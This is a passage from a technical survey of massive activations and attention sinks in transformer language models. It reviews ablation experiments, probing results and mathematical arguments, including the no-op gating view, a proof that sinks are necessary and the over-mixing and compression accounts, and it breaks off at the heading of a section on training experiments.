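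| Model | Test | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | WikiText perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| | C4 perplexity | 7.85 | infinite | 7.86 |
| | PG-19 perplexity | 8.57 | infinite | 8.59 |
| | Question accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | WikiText perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| | C4 perplexity | 7.22 | 5,526 | 7.22 |
| | PG-19 perplexity | 7.16 | 4,759 | 7.16 |
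| | Question accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroyed the model's ability to predict text. Its accuracy on five sets of questions fell to about the level of guessing, which would average roughly 40% because three sets have two options per question and the other two mostly have four. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their average values worked as well as keeping the real values.

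Normalization helps explain why the average is a good enough replacement for the large values. The two large values in LLaMA2-7B rise and fall nearly together, so normalization removes almost all of their variation.

The test applied the average only to activations that were already massive, so the model's computation still determined which tokens spiked. The result shows that the value at a spike token is effectively constant, but doesn't test whether the set of tokens that spike is also constant.

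### Removing the first tokens from the cache

In their streaming experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the sink tokens themselves from the cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. LLaMA2-13B failed without the first four tokens and recovered when the cache included them.

Deleting a sink does so much damage because it also raises the attention weights of all other tokens, by a factor of about 12 in the earlier softmax example.

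Models differ in how many first tokens they need. In LLaMA2-7B with a cache of 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 3,360 with no first tokens, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. For Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B, one token was enough. Eviction also hurt some of these models much less. When the first token was removed from the cache, perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B, but from 14.99 to 460 in MPT-7B. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models need several first tokens when their training texts do not all begin with the same token.

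In LLaMA2-13B, replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping the original words. The line breaks are the same for any text, so this replaces whole tokens with constants. It works because almost any token at the start of the input becomes a spike token, with nearly the same key and value vectors regardless of which token it is.

LLaMA2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models remained stable over texts of 4 million tokens when the first tokens stayed in the cache. The same few vectors still served as attention sinks long after the beginning of the text had stopped being relevant.

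### Zero and mean replacement in other models

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero and mean replacements on 18 models and found massive activations in all except OLMo-2-7B. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with a start marker before the text.

| Model | Unedited | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
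| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
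| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

The collapse is therefore not universal. Zeroing destroyed some models, damaged others and left GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 almost unchanged. The type of feed-forward block does not explain the difference. GPT-2, OPT, Phi-2 and the two Falcon models lack the gated block that LLaMA models use, yet Falcon-7B suffered badly, while Phi-4 has the gated block and hardly suffered. (For LLaMA2-7B, the infinite perplexity that Sun, Chen and colleagues reported is 8,977 here. Perplexity is an exponential, so the infinity may just be a numerical overflow.)

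Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for zeroing to do more damage in models where the large values rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly. Zeroing did little damage to Falcon-2-11B, where the values increase in several steps across the middle layers. A likely reason is that a single edit removes only what earlier layers have written. If later layers add more, they can rebuild the spike, so the edit tests only a brief absence of the large values.

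The mean replacement gave more consistent results. With a start marker, it reproduced the unedited WikiText perplexity to two decimals in all 14 affected models outside the Gemma-3 family. Without the marker, the two larger Gemma-3 models were exceptions:

| Model, without start marker | Text | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | WikiText | 8.47 | 266.79 | 9.00 |
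| | C4 | 14.31 | 540.92 | 15.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | WikiText | 14.35 | 15.87 | 14.91 |
| | C4 | 24.91 | 27.92 | 26.75 |

In Gemma-3-4B, the average repaired nearly all of the damage. In Gemma-3-12B, it repaired about 63% on WikiText and 39% on C4. The remaining damage could mean that these models use some of the variation in the values, or that the averages were too coarse. Owen and colleagues used one average for first tokens and one for all later spike tokens. If spikes on commas are usually larger than spikes on nouns, a shared average is wrong for both, even if each type has a constant value.

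Owen and colleagues found massive activations on nouns and adjectives such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. Subtracting a constant from only the first token and the delimiters would miss these.

The start marker also does more than hold the values that the experimenters zeroed. Gemma-2-9B had a perplexity of 7.09 when the marker was kept but its massive activations were set to zero, and 122.60 when the marker was removed. Later layers may rebuild the massive activations on the marker, or the model may need the marker for another reason.

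### Holding the dimensions fixed after every layer

Li held three massive dimensions at fixed values after every layer, either zero or the layer's median, so that later layers could not rebuild the large values. The median over all tokens is an ordinary small value, so both versions presumably remove the spike. Sun, Chen and colleagues preserved it because they averaged over massive activations only. Li measured the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and the average attention on the start marker.

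| Model | Attention on start marker, before and after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.675; 0.049 | 3.2; 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547; 0.550 | 3.8; 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640; 0.713 | 3.4; 9.2 |

In LLaMA3-8B, the sink almost disappeared, and the attention it had received spread out, from the equivalent of about 4 equally weighted tokens to about 47. The average share going to the current token or the one just before it hardly changed. Fixing three random dimensions instead raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any of the models.

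GPT-2 and Pythia-410m kept their sinks, so their attention to the first token does not depend on the large values in these three dimensions. Yet both models became far worse at predicting text. This may be because heads still attended to the first token but received a different value vector from it. Without the large values, normalization no longer shrinks the token's other entries, so a head that should add almost nothing may add a large vector.

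Zeroing GPT-2's massive activations in a single edit raised perplexity by 0.15, whereas Li's procedure, which holds three dimensions fixed on every token, raised it from about 45 to about 4,000. Later layers can rebuild the values after a single edit but not under Li's procedure. Li's procedure also removes any ordinary information in those dimensions, and it was tested on only eight sequences. GPT-2 may therefore still need its massive activations despite the small effect of zeroing them, but Li's result doesn't show how much of the damage comes from losing them rather than the other information.

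### Replacing the first principal component

Delisle and Tan edited a direction instead of individual dimensions. In a middle layer, they replaced each token's component along PC1 with the average over all tokens. If v is a vector of length 1 along PC1 and μ is the average activation, the edit is

h → h − (v · (h − μ)) v

They then repeated the test with a separate average for each token position. The table gives the loss for six of their eight models. The last column gives the share of variance that PC1 explains when they recalculate it without the first position of each text.

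| Model | Unedited | Overall mean | Position mean | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, without first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 95.7% | 91.6% |
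| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In LLaMA3.1-8B, replacing the component with its overall mean raised the loss from 2.600 to 4.610, which takes perplexity from about 13 to 100. This increase doesn't rule out a constant, because the overall mean removes the spike from the first token and gives every other token a small part of it. Using the mean for each position instead brought the loss back to 2.600, so a table with one number per position can replace the whole component.

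Part of this result follows from the causal mask. LLaMA3.1-8B had a start marker before each text, and the mask makes the marker's vector identical in every text, so its position mean is exactly the real value. The new finding is that averages are also sufficient at all later positions. GPT-2 is a stricter test because it adds no marker by default and the first word varies. Replacing its values with the position mean worsened the result by only 0.004.

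In Qwen2.5-7B, the position mean repaired about two-thirds of the damage but left the loss at 4.437, compared with 2.578 for the unedited model. Spike tokens at varying positions may account for the remaining damage, although this is an inference from the last column of the table and the replacement test does not show it directly. Without the first position, PC1 loses its dominance in LLaMA3.1-8B but still explains 99.7% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, so some later tokens must also have very large components. If 1 text in 20 has a spike of 10,000 at position 30 and the others have none, the position mean is 500, which removes 95% of the spike in one text and adds a false spike in the other 19. A table indexed by position cannot represent such a spike, even if its value is exactly 10,000 every time.

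The other models mostly fit this explanation. Both Pythia models in the table keep a dominant PC1 when the first position is excluded, and using the position mean still causes some damage in both. Gemma-2-2B seems to be an exception, but its PC1 share falls to 14.9% when Delisle and Tan also exclude special tokens. A more direct test would average over spike tokens only and write the result wherever a spike occurs. Owen and colleagues used that kind of average, but they included no Qwen models.

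Delisle and Tan also removed the PC1 component from the output of single early feed-forward blocks. In LLaMA3.1-8B, removing it from the block in the second layer raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910, far more than the edit in the middle layer did. Restoring the original PC1 component at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.819. By then, the layers in between had processed the text without the spike, and the damage had spread to other directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the component from the block in the fourth layer had a similar effect. In GPT-2, removing it from either of the two blocks with the largest outputs along PC1 did no harm, which suggests that no single block produces the model's spike.

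### What probes can read from PC1

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of a text from internal activations. Delisle and Tan trained probes to classify texts by sentiment, news topic or emotion, using activations averaged over the first 64 tokens. Probes given only PC1 reached 38 to 40% accuracy, averaged over four tasks. Random guessing would give about 35%, since the tasks have two, four, two and six classes. Probes given the full activation reached 79 to 86%, and removing PC1 from it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model.

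PC1 therefore contains almost no information about the topic or tone of a text, even though it accounts for most of the variance. However, the averaging discards the positions of the spikes, which limits what we can conclude from this result.

Another set of probes predicted how much attention a token would give to the first token, averaged over the heads in the next layer. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

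| Model | R² from PC1 alone | R² from the activation without PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.000 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.004 | 0.735 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.011 | 0.850 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.016 | 0.744 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.009 | 0.942 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.011 | 0.898 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.126 | 0.913 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.214 |

In most models, a token's PC1 component barely predicts how much the token attends to the sink, while the rest of its activation predicts this well. This fits how attention works, because the sink's key is nearly constant, so attention to it varies with the attending token's query and the other available keys. PC1 scored higher in Gemma-2-9B, but this is not remarkable because some random directions scored even higher. In Qwen2.5-7B, neither part predicted attention to the first token well. If later tokens also act as sinks in that model, a token's attention to the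 first one would depend on which other sinks precede it, which may be hard to predict from the token's own activation.

PC1 carries some information about position. In LLaMA3.1-8B, removing it lowered the R² for predicting the logarithm of a token's position from 0.949 to 0.739, and the R² for predicting how surprising the next token is from 0.551 to 0.192. Both drops may occur because a large PC1 component marks the start of the text, where the next word is hard to guess.

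### Constant values and variable decisions

A spike with a constant value can still take part in a computation that depends on the input. Suppose a spike always has the same value but can occur on any of 128 tokens. Its location can carry up to 7 bits of information, even though its value carries none. The attention it receives adds more information, because each head at each later token can weight it differently.

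Mean replacement tests only whether the spikes' values can be held constant. It does not change which tokens have spikes, and later tokens can still attend to those tokens as much or as little as before. Even though mean replacement succeeds in most models, where spikes occur and how heads use them could still vary widely between texts.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) tested what determines where secondary sinks form. These sinks appear after the first token, at positions that vary from text to text. The experimenters replaced the vector of a token that was about to become a secondary sink with the average vector of non-sink tokens. Doing this in an early layer often prevented the sink from forming, and swaps in later layers were more effective. The sink's location therefore depends on what the early layers have computed about that token, and seems to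 be settled gradually over several of them.

In graph language models, attention to a constant token can depend on the input. These models process a network of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, as a series of tokens. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) reports that pruning the sink tokens, swapping them or moving them to the front gave no sign that they were the main carriers of information about the graph. In one model, LLaGA, the two strongest sinks were always padding, which fills the places left empty when an item has few neighbors. The padding contained no information about the graph, but it received a larger share of attention when there were fewer real neighbors.

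### Sinks as tags: "catch, tag, release"

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, argue that a model can use sinks to label groups of tokens, a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". Certain tokens attend to a sink (catch), and the attention block adds the sink's value vector to each of them (tag). The tokens then continue through the residual stream (release), where later layers can distinguish them from untagged tokens.

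A small two-layer model shows how this works. Its task is to average the numbers after a separator, which can occur anywhere in the sequence. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s) for some large s. The example sequence is 5, 2, separator, 4, 6, with s = 100.

1. In the first layer, the logit between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For the number 4, the logit is 100 with the separator, 21 with the 5, 9 with the 2 and 17 with itself. Softmax gives nearly all the weight to the separator, and the same happens for the number 6. The 5 and the 2 cannot see the separator because of the causal mask.
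2. The separator's value vector is (0, 100). Adding it turns 4 into (4, 99) and 6 into (6, 99). The second entry of every other token, including the separator, becomes 0.
3. In the second layer, the last token's logits depend only on the second entry of the other vectors. They are huge for the two tagged tokens and 0 for the rest, so each tagged token gets half of the weight. The output is the average of the first entries, (4 + 6)/2 = 5.

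Zhang and colleagues prove that the output approaches the correct average for any sequence as s grows. The theorem shows only that one particular set of parameters works, although their abstract presents the mechanism as necessary for such tasks.

In this example, the tag is the same vector in every text, but the tokens that receive it vary, and the second layer can use this to locate the separator. Subtracting the tag from every token would preserve this information, since tagged and untagged tokens would still differ, but subtracting it only from the tagged tokens would erase it.

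The evidence from a real model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium. When they plotted the head's outputs along their main directions of variation, the tokens grouped by which sink they had attended to. Similar groups appeared in layer 17. This shows that the tags are still present many layers later, but not that layer 17 uses them.

A second line of evidence comes from pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. The OATS pruning method also keeps a few broad patterns in each weight matrix as a separate low-rank term. Removing this term from one layer's attention matrices made the sinks of a head there disappear. Models pruned with two other methods, which have no such term, lost a sink in another head. All three methods gave similar accuracy on exam questions without worked examples, but accuracy rose more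 with OATS when the prompt included up to five examples. This fits the tagging account, since a model presumably has to keep the examples apart. However, the pruning methods change weights throughout the model, so sinks may not have caused the difference.

Zhang and colleagues see no conflict between tagging and the view of sinks as fixed biases. They suggest that the fixed-bias view describes the first token, while tagging describes sinks later in the text. The first token cannot tag a segment because every later token can attend to it. Tagging is still hard to reconcile with the measurements of LLaMA2-7B, where normalization makes a first token and a delimiter almost identical. Their value vectors would then be nearly the same, and their tags hard to tell apart. The sinks in Phi-3 Medium may be more distinct, or small but consistent differences may be enough to separate the tags.

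### Other evidence that sinks contribute something

Su and colleagues define sinks partly by their low information content, so a token that held useful content would not count as a sink. The definition therefore cannot establish whether heavily attended tokens lack useful content.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that a sink does more than switch a head off. The first token's value vectors are small, but they tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens. The paper sets the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and concludes that the sink normally cancels the weak contributions of tokens that get little attention. This is evidence that the sink adds something to the head's output. However, a fixed vector could have the same effect if the value vectors of meaningful tokens share a common direction that it can oppose.

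In models that process sound, video and text together, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that zeroing the largest dimension of the sinks' keys reduced attention to them and lowered performance on two benchmarks. The paper concludes that the keys carry meaningful information. But zeroing a value shows only that the model needs it, and a model can also fail badly when it loses a constant, as LLaMA2-7B did. The paper also reports consistent gains from inserting information into sink tokens, so later tokens can evidently use content placed there, whether or not the unmodified model provides any.

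*BOS Summary* (2026) reached a similar result by changing the mask. It lets the start marker attend to the whole prompt while the model processes it, and keeps the usual causal mask for every other token. The marker can then collect content from the text and pass it on. This improved reasoning about both images and text in several models without adding parameters. The first token therefore lacks information because the ordinary mask blocks it from attending to the rest of the prompt, and the heads that attend to it can use more than a constant.

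## Mathematical arguments: why a softmax head needs somewhere to send its attention

Most models work almost as well when the values on their spike tokens are replaced with averages, yet the attention those tokens receive still varies from text to text. The "no-op" argument explains both facts: a head attends to a harmless token when its output would not be useful. A 2026 theorem proves this argument for one particular task. A competing explanation is that sinks keep deep networks from blending their tokens.

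### How a head does nothing

If a head attends to two ordinary tokens with scalar values 3 and 5, and the first gets weight a, the output is 3a + 5(1 − a). This always lies between 3 and 5, so no choice of logits can bring it to zero. If a sink with value 0 replaces the first token, the output becomes 5(1 − a), which falls to 0.05 when the sink's weight reaches 99%. To get that weight, the sink's logit must exceed the other token's by ln 99, or about 4.6. With 1,000 ordinary tokens of equal logit instead of one, the gap must be ln 99,000, or about 11.5.

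The sink's value doesn't have to be zero, as long as it is the same in every text. Write c for the sink's logit, b for its value vector and s(j) for the logits of the other tokens. Let m be the output the head would give if the sink were absent. The head's actual output is then

output = b + g · (m − b), where g = 1 / (1 + exp(c − ln Σ exp(s(j))))

The number g is the share of attention that does not go to the sink. It is close to 0 when no other token matches the query and close to 1 when one matches very well. A head with a sink is therefore an ordinary head multiplied by a gate, plus a constant b. An analyst can subtract b from the output at every token without losing information, which leaves g · (m − b), the part that depends on the text.

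Measurements suggest that b is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token is also a suitable sink because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting its vector, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes. *Attention Sink in Transformers* discusses this "no-op" argument alongside explanations based on outlier circuits and implicit biases.

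### Heads that are active on some texts and dormant on others

If a sink is the "off" position of a gate, a head should use it on some texts but not others. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found such a head in LLaMA2-7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero). It attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia prose, but to many different tokens on GitHub code. Setting the head's output to zero made predictions much worse on code and hardly changed them on prose. They call the head active on code and dormant on prose, and report that many other heads also depend on context, though the conditions are often harder to interpret.

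*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma-7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the paper's example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

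### A small model of how sinks grow

To study how training produces such a head, Guo and colleagues designed a task with an alphabet of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. But a "t", an "e" or a space is followed by a copy of the character before it, so "at" is followed by "a".

The trained model had one layer, with a single attention head and a feed-forward block. Removing the feed-forward block ruined the random-character predictions but left some ability to copy, while removing the head ruined only the copying. On ordinary characters, the head put most of its attention on the start marker, whose value vector became the shortest of all.

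A simplified version of the model explains why. At an ordinary character, the feed-forward block already outputs the correct log-probabilities, ln p. The model's full output is

ln p + (e^α β + Σ M(k) ξ(k) e(k)) / (e^α + M)

Here α is the head's logit for the start marker, and β is the marker's value vector. There are M other tokens, all with their logits set to zero, and M(k) of them are the character k. Each copy of k has a value vector of size ξ(k) in the direction e(k), which raises the score of k.

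Everything the head adds is an error unless it raises all 64 scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose β is constant in this sense. The remaining error then shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−α) as α grows. Near its minimum the loss depends on the square of the error, so its slope shrinks as e^(−2α), and gradient descent gives

dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), and therefore α ≈ ½ ln t

where t is training time. The attention that doesn't go to the sink falls in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as much training. The sink keeps growing long after the predictions have become nearly perfect, which is also what happened in the trained model.

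Now hold α fixed and let β change. Training moves it towards

a constant − e^(−α) Σ M(k) ξ(k) e(k)

The second term exactly cancels what the other characters contribute. This resembles the finding in *Contribution Weights* that the first token's value vectors point away from those of meaningful tokens. When α is large, the canceling term is tiny and only the constant remains. With random starting values, the length of β falls by a factor of about √64, or 8.

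Guo and colleagues call this process mutual reinforcement. A small, constant value vector makes the start marker safer to attend to, and more attention on the marker makes any variation in its value vector more harmful. However, their theorem treats the two changes separately, with β fixed in one part and α fixed in the other.

The theorem also allows a perfect solution without a sink. For any α, even a small one, the loss reaches its minimum if β cancels the other contributions exactly. This is possible because the derivation assumes that the counts M(k) are the same at every position. In real text the counts change with each new token, so no single β can cancel the contributions at every position. A large α reduces the error whatever the counts are.

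Guo and colleagues looked for the same process in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, using one short prompt. In layer 24, the combined attention on the first token and the period rose quickly to at least 90% and stayed there. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of these two tokens shrank. The sink's logit advantage grew roughly logarithmically over the same period, although Guo and colleagues rate this match as inconclusive in their summary.

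Across 128 random tokens, appended one at a time to the finished model's prompt, the logits for the sink varied much less than those for other tokens. In the gate formula, c is therefore nearly constant, and g depends mainly on how well the other tokens match the query.

### A task that requires a sink

The growth argument describes what training tends to produce, but a different training method might produce a model without sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one task, every accurate single-layer softmax model must have sinks, however it was trained.

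Each sequence in this task begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token has three entries that indicate its type (start marker, trigger or ordinary) and at least two content entries. The content entries are random, except for the start marker's, which are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start marker. At every other position it must output zero. For the sequence start, x, trigger t, y, the correct outputs are 0, 0, (x + t)/2, 0.

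Error here means the largest distance between output and target at any position of any possible sequence. **Theorem 1** covers a single attention layer with one head. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that every model with an error of at most η has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

attention on the start marker ≥ 1 − ε, at every position except the trigger

For example, high enough accuracy guarantees that at least 99% of attention goes to the start marker in at least 99.9% of sequences.

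The proof shows that a head without a sink would have to erase content it later needs:

1. The first token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the start marker's value vector has a length of at most η.
2. Suppose that at some ordinary position the head gives an ordinary token z at least a share γ of its attention. The output there must also be close to zero. By comparing this sequence with shorter ones, the proof shows that z's value vector has a length of at most 4η/γ. The value matrix has nearly erased z.
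3. If this happens with more than a negligible probability, the erased tokens include two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one content entry and agree in all others.
4. Now place each of them between the start marker and a trigger t. The correct outputs, (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, are clearly different. But the start marker and the erased token contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are nearly multiples of t's value vector. They cannot match two targets that differ in another direction.

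With an error η of 0.001 and a share γ of 10%, an erased token's value vector has a length of at most 0.04. By the inequalities in the proof, two erased tokens can then differ by at most about 0.24 in the relevant entry. In Ran-Milo's experiments the content ranged from −1 to 1, so such a head could erase only tokens whose content fell within a narrow range. This argument covers positions before the trigger. The proof covers later positions by moving the trigger to the end of the sequence and applying the same argument.

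**Theorem 2** extends the result to several layers, but guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more ordinary positions, with high probability over sequences in which the trigger is third or later. It covers single-head attention layers without residual connections, normalization or feed-forward blocks. The proof also needs extremely accurate models. If each of D layers leaves a share ε of the second token's attention on that token itself, the whole stack preserves only ε^D of the token's original content. For ε = 0.01 and four layers this is 10⁻⁸, so the proof guarantees a 99% sink only when the error is around a billionth or less. Ran-Milo trained the models in the experiments to errors of about 0.01, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the sinks found in the deeper ones, although they are consistent with it.

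**Theorem 3** shows that a single layer can solve the task exactly with ReLU attention instead of softmax. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In Ran-Milo's version, the head then divides each score by the number of tokens so far, excluding the start marker. The weights don't have to sum to one and can all be zero. The layer solves the task if the trigger gives a score of 1 to itself and to every ordinary token, and all other scores are zero. In the trained ReLU models, attention to the start marker stayed near zero.

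Theorem 1 holds for any attention function whose weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never raises another token's weight. The exponential in softmax is therefore not what forces the sink. Even a function that can output exact zeros would need a sink if its weights had to sum to one and it met the second condition.

The assumption of one head per layer matters more. Two heads in the same layer can solve the task without a sink at any ordinary position:

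- At ordinary positions, both heads spread their attention evenly. The second head's value matrix is the negative of the first's, so their outputs cancel.
- At the trigger, the first head averages the content tokens, and the second attends only to the start marker, whose value vector is zero.

Theorem 1 therefore can't extend to layers with several heads in its present form. Real transformers have many heads per layer, so training may tend to produce sinks even though other solutions exist. Ran-Milo's experiments suggest the same. In a trained model with two layers of two heads, all four heads had strong sinks, although a canceling pair was possible. In a model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink.

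None of these theorems requires massive activations. The start marker in Ran-Milo's task is a vector of length 1, and the query and key matrices can produce the wide logit gap by themselves. The one-layer models of Guo and colleagues also had sinks without an unusually long start-marker vector. Such long vectors appeared only in models with three or more layers. The theorems also apply only to attention whose weights must sum to some positive amount. Ran-Milo exempts gated attention, which can switch a head off without a sink by multiplying its output by a factor near zero.

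### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason for sinks, which is that they help deep models keep their tokens distinct by reducing how much each layer mixes them. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging makes token vectors more alike. If each layer moves one token's vector 10% of the way towards another's, only 3.4% of the original difference remains after 32 layers. If each layer moves it by 1%, about 72% remains.

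The paper distinguishes two forms of the problem. In rank collapse, all token vectors approach their common average as the number of layers grows. In representational collapse, the last two tokens are the same word, and their vectors become nearly identical as the text before them gets longer. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse but not the reverse.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the start of the network affects token j at the end. Their bound adds up all the routes the change can take:

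sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L · Σ over routes (product of the weights along the route)

L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. With one head, the weight of each step is the attention weight, and the residual connection adds 1 if the change stays at the same token. In two layers, a change can move from token 2 to token 3 in either the first layer or the second. If every relevant attention weight is 0.3, each route contributes 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39, for a total of 0.78. If a sink reduces these weights to 0.01, the total is about 0.02.

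This is only an upper limit, so there may be little mixing even when its value is large. The derivation also leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing one token would alter them.

The bound grows with depth and context length, which led Barbero and colleagues to predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They tested the first prediction on three LLaMA3.1 models, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts:

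| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with at least 80% of attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The trend fits, but the "do nothing" argument could also explain it. A model with 16,128 heads can have more specialized heads, each relevant to less text and so dormant more often.

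The test of the second prediction used small models of about 120 million parameters, all trained on the same amount of text but cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer pieces had many. All the models had similar losses.

They also changed one word in a paragraph about Shakespeare, from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma-7B. The change spread to other tokens much more when they removed the start marker. This is weaker evidence, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways, and that damage could explain the wider spread. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first position, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

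Residual connections also make the danger smaller than the theory of pure averaging suggests. Li averaged GPT-2's attention patterns over the heads in each layer, multiplied the results across all 12 layers, and measured how much of a difference between tokens could survive. With attention alone, 0.05% could survive. When each layer kept half of the token's own vector, as a rough imitation of the residual connection, 41% could. Li concludes that no catastrophic blending occurs in that case.

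In both accounts, sinks make heads inactive, and Barbero and colleagues themselves describe a sink as an approximate no-op. The accounts differ on when a model should need one. Ran-Milo found nearly all the attention on the start marker in one-layer models with 16-token sequences, and Guo and colleagues also found sinks in one-layer models. The over-mixing account doesn't explain these cases, because a one-layer model with short inputs should have little need to limit mixing.

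The "do nothing" argument is harder to reconcile with the models trained on 128-token pieces. Heads that are useful only sometimes should need an "off" position in short texts too, since Theorem 1 applies to sequences of just four tokens. Those small models may have had few such heads, or their heads may have canceled one another.

The accounts also require different things of the sink's value vector. For a head to do nothing, the value must be near zero or a constant that the rest of the network can absorb. To limit mixing, the value can be any size as long as it doesn't vary with the text. A deep model in which every head is useful at every position would be a decisive test, because the over-mixing account predicts sinks there and the "do nothing" argument does not.

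### One long vector dominates the whole matrix

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) addresses very long token vectors, which the theorems about sinks do not cover. In the middle layers of many language models, the token vectors of a text appear to be concentrated in very few directions, a pattern researchers call a compression valley. The paper proves that making the start-marker vector long enough produces this pattern.

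A simple form of the argument takes two steps. Put the token vectors x(0), x(1) and so on into a matrix, one per row. The squares of the matrix's singular values, σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ …, add up to the total squared length of all the vectors. The largest, σ₁², is the most squared length that any single direction can account for. The direction of x(0) accounts for at least the squared length of x(0) itself, so

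σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ |x(0)|² / Σ |x(i)|²

The average values of 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B give a spike token's vector a length of about 2,968. Suppose a text has one such token and 4,095 others whose vectors have a length of 30. The squared lengths are about 8.81 million for the spike token and 3.69 million for the others combined, so one direction holds at least 70% of the total. In a text of 128 tokens, the spike token would account for nearly 99%.

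The usual measure of compression is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when all directions have equal shares. If the other 4,095 vectors were at right angles to the spike and to one another, the spike would reduce the entropy to about 37% of its maximum, even though those 4,095 vectors would have no similarity to one another. One very long vector can therefore produce low entropy without the blending that concerns Barbero and colleagues.

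This matches Delisle and Tan's finding that PC1 in LLaMA3.1-8B lost its dominance when they left out the first position. It also explains why a single direction can dominate the statistics that sparse autoencoders are trained to reproduce.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* measured attention sinks and compression in six models, including LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and two Pythia models. Changes in the length of the start marker's vector correlated with entropy (r = −0.9) and with the share of heads that had sinks (r = 0.58). The paper presents sinks and compression as two consequences of massive activations, but its proof shows only that massive activations must produce compression. A head need not attend to a long vector, because normalization removes the vector's length before the head computes a key.

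## Training experiments: which design choices create or remove the large values and the sinks

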